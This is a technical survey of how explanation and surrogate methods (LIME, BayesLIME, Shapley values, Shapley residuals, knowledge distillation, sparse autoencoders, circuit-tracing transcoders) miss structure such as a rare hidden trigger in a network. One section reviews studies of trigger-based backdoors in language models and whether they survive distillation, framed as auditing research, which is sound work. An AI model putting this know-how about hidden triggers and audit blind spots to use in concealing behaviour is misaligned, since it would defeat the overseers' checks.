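$$y=\phi^{T}z+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right),\qquad \phi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2).$$

The first two parts are the linear formula and bell-curve error described earlier, with the added assumption that errors are smaller for perturbations close to $x$. The other two are starting assumptions about the weights $\phi$ and the size of the errors, the second of which is deliberately vague. BayesLIME then uses the perturbations to calculate an average and an interval for each weight. The averages match LIME's own weights if both methods use the same perturbations and proximity function. BayesLIME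 also estimates a distribution for the error $\epsilon$, based on how far the formula's predictions were from the network's outputs.

Visani and colleagues point out that this kind of data contains no noise, because the network itself computes the output for every perturbation. Each point therefore lies exactly on the surface that LIME approximates. (They conclude that LIME's default penalty on large weights, which is meant for noisy data, can only distort the result.) All of $\epsilon$ is therefore misfit, and the bell curve is a convenient way of describing it.

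Proposition 3.2 in the BayesLIME paper states the result mentioned earlier, that as the number of perturbations $N$ grows, the intervals shrink to zero while the error term settles at the bias of the linear formula. The weights converge on what the paper calls their "true" values. The proof writes the network's outputs as $Z\phi^*+\epsilon$, where the rows of $Z$ are the perturbations and $\phi^*$ holds the true weights, and it relies on $\epsilon$ averaging out. A deterministic network has no random $\epsilon$, but the argument still works if $\phi^*$ means the best linear fit, because the errors of a best linear fit are uncorrelated with each of the features. In the terms used earlier for test classes, the best linear formula passes every single-feature test, so an observer who can run only those tests cannot distinguish its errors from noise.

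Slack and colleagues use "true" in this sense when they check their intervals. They computed 95 per cent intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often these contained the weights from 10,000 perturbations. The figure was between 91 and 97 per cent for BayesLIME and between 88 and 98 per cent for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset. The intervals therefore predict well what a much longer run of the same method would produce, but they don't measure how well a linear formula describes the network.

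### The example network with ever more samples

To see both halves of the proposition on the example network, subtract one half from its output, so that it is always $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. Let every perturbation be a uniformly random string of 18 bits, and give them all equal weight. Slack and colleagues approximate the variance of each weight as $4s^2/(\bar\pi N)$, where $s^2$ is the average squared error and $\bar\pi$ the average proximity, which is 1 here. The linear formula can't predict the XOR at all, so $s^2$ is 0.25 and the standard error of each weight is

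$$\sqrt{\frac{4\times 0.25}{N}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

As the number of perturbations grows, the weights of bits 1 and 2 converge to zero, but the residual variance stays at 0.25. The weights are typically off by about 0.1 with 100 perturbations and by about 0.01 with 10,000.

At 100 perturbations, the explanation looks unstable in the usual way, and a careful user would notice that something was wrong. The largest of the 18 weights will typically be about 0.2, and the bit that gets it varies randomly from run to run. Bit 1 or bit 2 has the largest weight in only about one run in nine. Since all the weights are practically equal, S-LIME would find no bit with a reliable lead and would probably keep drawing perturbations until it reached its cap.

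At 10,000 perturbations the warning signs are weaker. Every run gives every bit a weight close to zero with a narrow interval around it, so a reader would naturally conclude that no bit matters. The ranking would need hundreds of billions of perturbations to separate bits 1 and 2 reliably from the other bits, and it would then put them last. The best linear formula with a constant term gives those two bits a weight of exactly zero and, because of the trigger, gives each of the other sixteen a weight of 1/65,536.

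The trigger appears in only one perturbation in 65,536. A typical LIME run of 5,000 perturbations has about a 7 per cent chance of including it, and in half of those cases the output would have been 1 anyway. Because the perturbations are uniform and equally weighted, LIME would give the same near-zero weights for any input, even one that contained the trigger.

Exact Shapley values do better. Take the same input as before, which starts with 11 and is far from the trigger. The network's average output is about one half. Knowing either bit 1 or bit 2 alone leaves it there, and knowing both brings it down to 0. Whichever of the two bits joins second gets the whole change, and each is second in half of the orders:

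$$\phi_1=\phi_2\approx\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac12\times\left(-\tfrac12\right)=-0.25.$$

The other sixteen values are practically zero. This explanation has no sampling error and correctly identifies the two bits that matter, but it doesn't contain the XOR rule. A network that outputs 1 minus the average of the first two bits has the same Shapley values at this input. Flipping both bits changes that network's output from 0 to 1, while the example network's output stays at 0.

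Exact Shapley values can also reveal the trigger, but only if someone chooses to explain an input that contains it. For the all-1s input, each of the sixteen trigger bits gets about +0.056, while bits 1 and 2 get about −0.20 each. The sixteen equal values are a strong hint that those bits act together.

### Is a large error term a fair warning?

A defender of LIME could reply that the method doesn't hide any of this. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, but that one can estimate how well the explanation fits the perturbed inputs and show the user the result. On the example network, the residual variance is 0.25, the same as the variance of the output, so a user who sees it can tell that the formula explains none of the output's variation.

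There is some evidence that such warnings help. Slack and colleagues use the error term to score the quality of an explanation. For each of 15 images of handwritten digits, they generated explanations with different numbers of perturbations, then chose the best LIME explanation by fit and the best BayesLIME explanation by error score. They hid the parts of the image that each chosen explanation marked as most important and asked 31 people to name the digit. People were wrong 30.7 per cent of the time with BayesLIME's explanations and 25.7 per cent with LIME's, which suggests that the error score led to somewhat better explanations.

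But a reader cannot tell from a large error whether there is a rule to find. A linear formula fitted to a network that computed the first bit of a SHA-256 hash would also have a residual variance of about 0.25. BayesLIME reports the same number for the hash and the XOR, although "noise" describes the hash much better, since a test of two bits reveals the XOR. BayesLIME's bell curve also has the wrong shape, because it makes zero the most likely error, while the error on the example network is always about one half in size.

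The warning also disappears when the missing behaviour is rare. Suppose a network copies bit 1 except when bits 3 to 18 are all 1, in which case it always outputs 1. A linear formula that gives bit 1 a weight of 1 is wrong on one input in 131,072 and explains 99.997 per cent of the variance in the output. The error term is tiny, and the explanation is stable and accurate on average, but it omits the trigger.

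KernelSHAP's usual check is whether the Shapley values add up to the network's output, which they always do because the method forces them to. In Patel's 3,240 SHAP explanations, the largest discrepancy was about $2\times10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, and he notes that it carries no information about stability. The check doesn't detect misfit either. On the example network, the additive formula is exact for coalitions that contain both of the first two bits or neither, but it is off by 0.25 for the half that contain only one.

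Patel's results on real data show that LIME's explanations can be repeatable without fitting the model closely. Two runs on the same person ranked the features almost identically, with a median rank correlation of 0.944. Yet the median explanation accounted for only 54.5 per cent of the (weighted) variance in the forest's outputs near that person, and a fifth of the explanations accounted for less than half. Switching to three equally wide age bins changed LIME's weight for age about three times as much as a rerun did, but barely changed the median fit, which went from 0.545 to 0.544.

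LIME also measures its fit on its own perturbations, which may not resemble real inputs. Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, compared LIME's altered newsgroup posts with real posts similar to the one being explained. With samples of 20 or more, a statistical test distinguished the two for all 717 posts they examined. How well a surrogate fits altered text is therefore only indirect evidence of how well it fits real text. They also judged the surrogates' agreement with the classifier hardly acceptable, and found even worse agreement for a network that labels photographs.

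Zhang and colleagues show how easily a repeatable explanation can be mistaken for a correct one. They also applied LIME to a model of COMPAS, a system that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. They had no access to COMPAS itself, so they trained a random forest to imitate its scores and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. The same five features, including race and age, came up consistently. They considered these explanations trustworthy because they varied little between runs and agreed for both defendants. But in their own synthetic data, the wrong features had dominated over 100 runs. The COMPAS result is therefore only weak evidence that the five features are the right ones, though it is a good reason to investigate further, as they recommend.

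### Measuring what the explanation leaves out

If the misfit has structure, one can try to report the structure along with the explanation. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, do this for Shapley values. They begin with a made-up university that decides on admissions using only gender $g$ and department $d$, each coded as 1 or −1, with the score

$$f(g,d)=g+d-2dg.$$

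It admits applicants whose score is above zero, which happens only when $g$ and $d$ have opposite signs. For an applicant with $g=d=1$, the score is 0. Learning the gender first raises the expected score by 1, but learning it second lowers the score by 1, so the Shapley value of gender is zero, as is that of department. Even an exact explanation, with no sampling error, therefore gives gender no importance, although the decision depends on it.

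To detect such cases, Kumar and colleagues look at every change $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ as well as the average. They find the closest approximation to these changes that could come from a single function on the coalitions, and call what is left the *Shapley residual* of feature $i$. The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition, in which case its Shapley value describes its effect completely. If the residuals of several features add up to zero, the group doesn't interact with anything outside it.

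The residuals make the example network's missing rule easy to find. Far from the trigger, bits 1 and 2 have large residuals that cancel each other, while the other sixteen bits have almost none. A reader can conclude that bits 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and then find the rule by running the network on their four combinations. The error term in BayesLIME comes from the same kind of mismatch but gives only its size.

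Kumar and colleagues also found a case in a small decision tree trained on real data to predict from the time of day and the light level whether an office was occupied. For a light level of 320 at 10 o'clock, learning the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known. Because these two effects nearly cancelled, the Shapley value of light was close to zero, which would normally mean that light hardly mattered. The large residual was a sign of this cancellation.

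*Interaction indices* are an alternative that gives groups of features their own share of the output. In the example network, the Shapley–Taylor index for pairs assigns −0.5 to bits 1 and 2 together and almost nothing to either bit alone, which is closer to the rule than assigning −0.25 to each. But Kumar and colleagues point out that some of these indices can be zero for two features that interact only when a third is present. A nonzero residual would still show that each of the two features interacts with something.

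Computing the residuals requires the value of every coalition, so Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, while the sepsis network has 600. They also leave open whether seeing the residuals would help people make better decisions. The residuals depend on the input as much as the Shapley values do. For the input with eight of its sixteen trigger bits set to 0, no coalition raises the chance of the trigger above 1 in 256, so the trigger barely affects even an exact calculation over all 262,144 coalitions.

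## Where distilled copies disagree with the original

LIME misses an XOR because its linear formula can't express one. A surrogate that is itself a neural network doesn't have this limit. In *distillation*, a network called the *student* learns to copy another called the *teacher*, usually to get a smaller network that takes less compute to run, but sometimes for an audit. Even a student with the same architecture as its teacher can disagree with it on a fifth of new inputs or more. Such disagreement can't be explained only by the surrogate being too simple.

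### How a teacher's rule becomes a student's probability

A classifier turns a score, or *logit*, for each label into a probability, as a language model does for tokens. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the top label alone. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the loss for one input as

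$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}=-\tau^2\sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_t}{\tau}\right)\log\sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_s}{\tau}\right),$$

where $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the logits of teacher and student, and $\sigma_j$ is the resulting probability of label $j$. A *temperature* $\tau$ above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so unlikely labels count for more. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often add a term for the true labels, but Stanton and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because they wanted the closest possible copy.

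The student can't match the teacher everywhere if it can't tell two kinds of input apart. Suppose a teacher approves loan applications of type A with probability 0.99 and those of type B with probability 0.01, and three quarters of applications are type A. A student that can't separate the types has to give them all the same probability $q$. At a temperature of 1, its average loss is

$$-\bar p\log q-(1-\bar p)\log(1-q),\qquad \bar p=0.75\times 0.99+0.25\times 0.01=0.745,$$

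which is lowest when $q=\bar p$. The student therefore gives every application a 74.5 per cent chance, although the teacher is almost certain about each one.

That figure is the correct overall frequency, but the student doesn't learn it at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 4, the student averages the flattened probabilities, which are 0.76 and 0.24, and its output is 0.89 once the temperature is set back to 1. At very high temperatures it averages the logits instead, and its output at a temperature of 1 is 0.91.

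The loss also barely changes when a student learns a rare rule. On the example network, a student that always answers one half has an average loss of 0.69. Learning the XOR reduces this to about 0.0001, and learning the trigger as well removes only the remaining 0.0001.

### Identical networks that disagree

Stanton and colleagues used two measures of fidelity. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of test inputs to which teacher and student give the same top label. *Predictive KL* compares all the probabilities by averaging $\sum_j p_t(j)\log\big(p_t(j)/p_s(j)\big)$ over the test inputs. It is zero only if the two networks' probabilities match exactly.

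They began with an easy case, training LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on only 200 handwritten digits. They then used its outputs on a much larger set of images to train a student with the same architecture. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99 per cent of the test set. Since the teacher was only about 85 per cent accurate, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

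Agreement was much lower for ResNet-56, a larger network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Teacher and student again had the same architecture, but their agreement stayed below 80 per cent even when Stanton and colleagues added 50,000 synthetic images to the training data.

Raw agreement also overstates how much a student has copied, because any two accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The weakest agrees with the strongest on at most 60 per cent of inputs, while the middle one agrees with it on at least 70 per cent.

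They therefore trained a control student by the same procedure but with an independent teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. In their experiments with altered training images, the control often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as the real student did, so much of the agreement reflects what accurate classifiers have in common. To find out whether a student has copied a teacher's peculiarities, one has to measure how much more it agrees with the teacher than the control does.

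Stanton and colleagues then tested three possible causes of the disagreement, including a lack of capacity in the student. Capacity can't explain the disagreement when the student and teacher have the same architecture, and doubling a student's depth raised its agreement with a group of teachers by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

Changing the training data made little difference either. With a teacher of five networks and a temperature of 4, flipping and cropping the training images gave 84.5 per cent agreement, and the best of the more elaborate alterations gave 86 per cent. In a separate test, using photographs the teacher had never seen gave at most about 85 per cent agreement.

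The main cause was optimisation, the process that adjusts the student's weights. Many students didn't match the teacher even on their own training images. With the heaviest alterations, identical networks agreed on only 60 per cent of them. In a simpler experiment with a smaller network, agreement on the training images rose only from 79 per cent after 300 passes through the data to 83 per cent after 5,000.

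A student with the teacher's own weights would match it perfectly, so they tried starting the student part of the way there, at

$$\theta_s=\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_r,$$

where $\theta_t$ holds the teacher's final weights and $\theta_r$ random ones. With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training still produced a student that often disagreed with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Giving the student the weights with which the teacher had *begun* its training made no difference.

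So the student had enough capacity to copy the teacher perfectly, but training didn't produce a perfect copy. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the student was too simple or that the teacher's behaviour was too complicated to copy. In practice, training can also stop well short of the minimum that the earlier multicalibration theorem assumes.

### Copying answers without copying the rule

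Newer studies have found closer links between students' accuracy and their agreement with the teacher in some settings and none in others. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on a fraction of the teacher's data and compared each with a student that learned from the true labels of the same examples. Distillation raised accuracy from 35 to 61 per cent with a tenth of CIFAR-100, but only from 74 to 77 per cent with all of it. Across these fractions and several datasets, the students that gained most in accuracy also gained most in agreement with the teacher. Stanton and colleagues had found that the two often diverge, but had mostly looked at students with as much data as their teachers. In both studies, agreement fell short of 100 per cent.

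Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks. Some small students gave the same final answer as a teacher with 14 billion weights on 89.1 per cent of one set of arithmetic problems and 94.5 per cent of another. But across 14 reasoning tasks, agreement with the teacher never had a significant positive correlation with student performance (which here seems to mean improvement through distillation), and on two tasks the correlation was significantly negative.

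Ramesh and colleagues also measured how much the wording of students' written reasoning overlapped with their teachers'. The overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on any task they tested. Students can evidently do well without following the teacher's steps, so matching answers are weak evidence that a student uses the teacher's rule.

### When students disagree with each other

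Two students of the same teacher can also differ from each other. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, separate this variation from the randomness in a single student's outputs. In one experiment, they added noise to a teacher that predicts house prices and trained 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance between linear students grew in proportion to the noise, and the variance between neural network students grew faster. Because the added noise was truly random, the experiment provides little evidence about how students treat a deterministic teacher.

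One of their theorems is more relevant to that question. It covers a linear teacher whose outputs contain no noise and linear students that each learn from a different random resample of the same inputs. The students all come out identical, because every sample lies exactly on the teacher's formula. If students of a noise-free teacher differ, noise in the teacher can't be the cause. A linear student of the XOR, for example, gets slightly different weights from each sample, as LIME did, because no linear formula fits. Neural-network students also varied when Cui and Pei resampled the data, but either misfit or training could have caused that. As with repeated runs of LIME, agreement between students doesn't prove that they copy the teacher well.

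With language models, distillation can also make real randomness look like a rule. Students usually see only one sampled answer to each question. When Cui and Pei trained ten students in this way to copy GPT-2 on biomedical questions, the students' answers varied less than the teacher's did. Where the teacher had several plausible answers, the students had mostly learned one. (In another test, where 20 students had the same starting weights and the same training answers, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, so the narrowing isn't universal.)

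Showing the students five answers per question instead of one roughly doubled the $R^2$ between their variability and the teacher's, from 0.071 to between 0.138 and 0.152, depending on the method. The variance between students rose from 0.015 to 0.017, so the extra answers did not make them more alike.

### Do the disagreements cluster?

Stanton, Lanzillotta, Ramesh and their colleagues report agreement averaged over a test set or a task, and Cui and Pei average their variances over inputs. Such averages can't show whether the disagreements are scattered or follow a pattern.

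Some studies of language models compare models token by token. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model wrote four solutions to each of 1,000 maths problems, and teacher and student then scored the same 5.24 million token positions. Their top choices differed at 13.93 per cent of the positions. The fifth of positions with the most disagreement accounted for 94 per cent of the loss.

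Some of this strong concentration is to be expected, because many tokens are easy to predict and leave little room for disagreement. The measurements were also taken before the student was distilled, so they reflect the difference between two existing models rather than the difference that remains after one has learned from the other.

Large disagreements between a distilled model and its original don't necessarily indicate mistakes. *DiffGate* (2026) compares a student with 1.7 billion weights to a teacher with 8 billion. On mathematics, their average disagreement was almost the same for correct and incorrect solutions. The largest gaps were often on ordinary words or identifiers rather than on the tokens where the reasoning went wrong.

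*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that disagreement between student and teacher follows a pattern across inputs. It examines methods that discourage a network from relying on misleading correlations in its training data, and finds that students become more biased than their teachers. A student that goes back to using such a correlation would disagree with its teacher mainly on inputs where the correlation fails. Agreement also increased as teacher and student became closer in size, so capacity plays some part.

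A more direct check would be to train a third model to predict, from the input alone, whether teacher and student will disagree. If it did better than chance on new inputs, the disagreements would have a pattern. This model is a test in the sense used for the regularity lemma, and it has the same weakness, since it can't learn about a trigger absent from its training inputs.

### Searching for disagreement near an input

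Researchers can also search for disagreements instead of relying on random inputs to find them. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) defines an *adversarial disagreement example* as an input $x$ on which teacher and student agree, but which has a neighbour $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ on which they disagree. For images, the distance is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

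They report the share of test images on which the two networks agree and a search finds no such neighbour. For students that learned by ordinary distillation, it fell quickly as the permitted change grew:

| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary distillation | Faithful distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.025 | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| | 0.2 | 68.7% | 91.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4/255 | 60% | 80% |
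| | 20/255 | 13% | 43% |

Faithful distillation is Lamb and colleagues' own method. During training, it searches for the neighbour where the student and teacher disagree most and trains the student to match the teacher there. All the figures are upper limits, because the search may miss some disagreements. They also calculated a guaranteed bound on how far the two networks' confidences could differ. For the ordinary student on digits, with changes of up to 0.2, the bound averaged 0.999, where the maximum is 1, so it ruled out almost no possible difference.

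These disagreements are repeatable, since two deterministic networks that disagree on an altered image will disagree on it every time. But the search finds a separate alteration for each image, so the results don't show that the alterations have anything in common.

A search of this kind can also miss a trigger. It changes the image step by step in whatever direction increases the disagreement, and an incomplete trigger may not increase it. On the example network, flipping a single bit turns agreement with the XOR surrogate into disagreement at only 34 of the 262,144 inputs, so at the rest a single flip gives the search no clue.

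### Does triggered behaviour survive distillation?

A *backdoor* is a trigger deliberately trained into a network. Because the experimenters know the rule in advance, they can check whether a student has learned it. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a trigger, and the teachers did so at least 98.5 per cent of the time. The students never saw an example of the backdoor. They learned either from text the teacher wrote or by matching the teacher's probabilities, using ordinary prompts or sequences of numbers.

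Students that learned from the text refused 1.72 per cent of triggered requests, compared with 2.19 per cent for the same models before distillation, so the backdoor had not transferred. Students that matched probabilities refused 20.47 per cent on average. The highest rate was 85.5 per cent, for a student of the teacher's size with a trigger made of words common in the training prompts ("name", "difference" and "many"). The same student still refused 41.5 per cent of requests when the trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic".

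The teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts therefore seem to contain traces of the backdoor that don't appear in its text, though the experiments don't show how. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found practically no transfer unless some of the student's training prompts contained the trigger, even though their students also matched probabilities. Part of the conflict may arise because they counted a response as a refusal only if it began with the exact sentence the teacher had learned. Mansurov and colleagues tried a similar measure, and every student scored zero because the students had paraphrased the sentence. One of those students had refused 85.5 per cent of the time, according to a language model acting as judge.

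In their main experiments, Sumit and colleagues put the string "tq" into 150 of the student's 3,000 training prompts. To see how specific the backdoor was, they also tested six other meaningless two-letter strings. When the trigger was at a random position in the prompt, one family of models, Qwen, gave these refusal rates:

| Prompt contains | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| "tq" | 96.3% | 16.1% |
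| Another two-letter string | 51.4% | 18.6% |
| Neither | 2.2% | 12.0% |

This resembles the averaging effect in the loan example. A student that couldn't tell the training prompts apart would refuse everything about 7 per cent of the time. The real student refused more often than that, but at almost the same rate with or without the trigger. Someone who studied only the student would see it refuse about one ordinary request in eight for no apparent reason, whereas the teacher refuses mainly when the prompt contains a strange string.

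When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, however, Llama students learned a more specific rule than their teachers. The teachers refused all prompts ending in "tq" and 71 per cent of those ending in another string. The students refused 97 per cent of the "tq" prompts and 6 per cent of the others.

As a control, Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using the fixed refusal as the answer to the 150 triggered prompts and human-written answers for the rest. They scored each student by its refusal rate for "tq" minus its average refusal rate for the other strings. Llama students scored 0.886 without a teacher and 0.910 with one, so they could learn almost the whole backdoor from the prompts. Qwen students, the smallest, scored 0.013 without a teacher and 0.513 with one. Even with a teacher, Qwen students learned almost nothing specific to "tq"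 when they were trained on 60 triggered prompts instead of 150.

Students can also learn a narrower trigger than the teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with "tq" only at the end of prompts also refused 44 to 89 per cent of prompts with "tq" in the middle, depending on the training run. Their students refused only 10 to 14 per cent of such prompts, although they still refused at least 85 per cent of prompts that ended in "tq". An auditor who worked out the trigger from the student would wrongly conclude that the teacher's trigger worked only at the end of a prompt.

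## What is left over when a network's internals are simplified

A distilled student only has to reproduce a network's outputs. Other surrogates rewrite the numbers inside the network in a simpler form, so their users can record exactly what that form leaves out on each input, which is called the residual. Most of these surrogates are deterministic, so the residual is a fixed function of the input and is "random" only if people choose to treat it as noise. The evidence in this section is about whether that choice is reasonable.

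### Sparse autoencoders and their error

At each layer, a language model represents each token by a list of a few thousand numbers, called an *activation*. People can seldom read anything from the individual numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i + e(x),$$

where $b$ is constant and each $d_i$ is a direction from a large learned dictionary. People can often say what a direction, or *feature*, stands for, such as text in French. The number $z_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature in the activation, and it is zero for nearly all features. The last term, $e(x)$, is whatever the sum misses, which researchers call the autoencoder's error or "dark matter". Training makes the error as small as possible while keeping few features active. A typical dictionary has about 16,000 features, with around 60 active at a time.

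Larger dictionaries leave less error, but the improvement seems to level off. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted the error with a formula that *The Geometric Wall* (2026) gives, for a fixed number of active features, as

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B,$$

where $n$ is the size of the dictionary and $B$ is a floor that no dictionary gets below. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted such a curve to one layer of the language model Gemma 2 9B. It puts the unexplained share of the variance at 31 per cent with 16,000 features, 22 per cent with a million and 19 per cent with infinitely many. The last figure is an extrapolation, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that nobody has proved such a floor for all methods.

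Gao and colleagues speculated that the floor comes from a part of the activation too dense for a few features to describe, such as Gaussian noise. To test this, they trained autoencoders on pure Gaussian data. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, so doubling the dictionary removes less than 3 per cent of the error on Gaussian data and about 16 per cent on real activations. The error from a Gaussian component would therefore shrink so slowly that it would look much like a floor.

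"Noise" here means that, over many texts, part of the activation varies like draws from a bell curve.

### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the error follows from the activation by a simple rule. They used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of every passage, which are easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activations. On 150,000 of these they fitted two linear predictors,

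$$\|e(x)\|^2 \approx a^\top x \qquad\text{and}\qquad e(x) \approx Mx,$$

one for the squared length of the error and one for the whole error vector. They scored both on the other 97,000.

The length predictor explained between 70 and 95 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, layer and autoencoder. The vector predictor explained between 15 and 72 per cent. Engels and colleagues summarise these results as over 90 per cent of the length and about half of the vector. The vector figures are averages over the coordinates, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns is not quite the same as a share of the total error. The vector predictor must do more than correct for autoencoders' tendency to make activations slightly too short, since its predictions point in a rather different direction from the activation itself.

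The error is predictable, as expected, but it is surprising how much of it a linear formula predicts, since linear formulas are among the weakest tests an observer can run.

A linear formula could predict half of the error vector even if the error were Gaussian noise. Suppose the autoencoder captured every feature perfectly and left only a Gaussian term $g$, with a mean of zero and no relation to the features. Because $g$ is part of the autoencoder's input $x$, a linear formula applied to $x$ can still recover some of it. In a direction where $g$ supplies half the variance of $x$, the best such formula explains half the variance of $g$.

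A linear function of $x$ explains 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the error's squared length, but it would explain none if the error were Gaussian noise of fixed width. A draw $g$ of such noise and its mirror image $-g$ are equally likely and equally long, so the squared length would be uncorrelated with every linear function of $x$. Part of the error may still be Gaussian, and a Gaussian whose width changed with the context might fit the lengths. But a constant noise term, like the nugget in a Gaussian process, would mispredict where the errors are large.

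When an autoencoder's dictionary grows, its errors also mostly stay in the same contexts and get smaller. Engels and colleagues took pairs of autoencoders for the same layer and predicted the larger one's error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's error by a constant. The predictions were good, but got worse as the difference in size increased. An auditor who compares two autoencoders of different sizes therefore doesn't have two independent checks.

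### The nonlinear remainder

Subtracting the linear prediction from the error leaves a remainder, $r(x) = e(x) - Mx$, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error. At the middle layers they studied most closely, when dictionaries grew and the number of active features was fixed, the linear part shrank but the remainder stayed about the same size. They infer that features the autoencoder hasn't yet learned lie mostly in the linear part.

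To check this, they took an autoencoder whose error was about half linear, and trained one new autoencoder on the linear part and another on the remainder. The new autoencoders failed to explain 54 per cent of the variance in the linear part and 59 per cent in the remainder. Features from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher for interpretability, as judged by a language model. But the remainder mattered to the network's predictions. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's output makes those predictions worse, and restoring either part of the error undid some of that damage, roughly in proportion to the part's size.

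These differences are small, come from one autoencoder, and do not show that the remainder is random. The remainder has an exact formula in terms of $x$. No linear formula can predict it from $x$ because the fitting procedure has already removed everything a linear formula could predict, just as the errors of BayesLIME's best linear formula are uncorrelated with each feature. In stronger tests, the autoencoders for earlier components of the network predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the remainder.

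How much structure an error contains also depends on the text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained only on clinical text. The specialised ones left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. Some of the general-purpose error on clinical text was therefore structure that a dictionary could have captured. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applies autoencoders trained on web text to computer code. Their errors contained regularities that a better dictionary would have captured, most clearly around whitespace.

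### Do these errors do more harm than random ones?

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether an autoencoder's errors act like noise spread evenly over all directions. If they do, replacing them with random vectors of the same length should make little difference. Using GPT-2 small and two million tokens, he replaced the activations at one layer with either the autoencoder's reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Changing only the lengths of the activations had almost no effect, so the difference came from the direction of the errors. For autoencoders trained on the attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

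Gurnee concluded that the errors were systematic rather than random, but he also doubted his baseline. A network might use only 500 of its 1,000 dimensions, in which case half of a random vector's squared length would lie in dimensions that have no effect. For small changes, the KL measure grows roughly with the square of the change, so this alone could produce a ratio of two.

A commenter on Gurnee's post raised another objection. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to every feature, so it changes each one only slightly. If an autoencoder had found the right features but got their strengths a little wrong, its good dictionary would concentrate the error on those few features, and the error would do more harm than a random vector.

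Engels and colleagues report that two later studies support the doubts about the baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel, and then Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random vectors with steps along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. The errors therefore seem to be no more harmful than other changes of equal size in directions that the network uses. This removes the case for calling them pathological, but it doesn't justify modelling them as evenly spread noise. On GPT-2 small, doing so would have underestimated their effect by a factor of two or more at every layer Gurnee tested.

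### Error nodes in circuit tracing

In *circuit tracing*, researchers try to follow how features at one layer produce features at the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing* with a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a network component's output from its input. They replaced the corresponding components of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder of ten million features. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These were all prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

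For a closer match, researchers study one prompt at a time and add corrections for the transcoder's errors on it. These corrections appear in the diagram of the computation as *error nodes*, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the corrected model matches the original exactly, but only on that prompt, because the corrections are specific to the input. Like the sum check in KernelSHAP, the match holds by construction, so it is no evidence that the features explain the output.

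Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the computation avoids the error nodes. Their *replacement score* is the share of influence, over all paths from the prompt to the output, that passes through features alone. Their *completeness score* measures the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, and gives more weight to important nodes. They compared their transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, with a set of ordinary ones that each cover a single layer:

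| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

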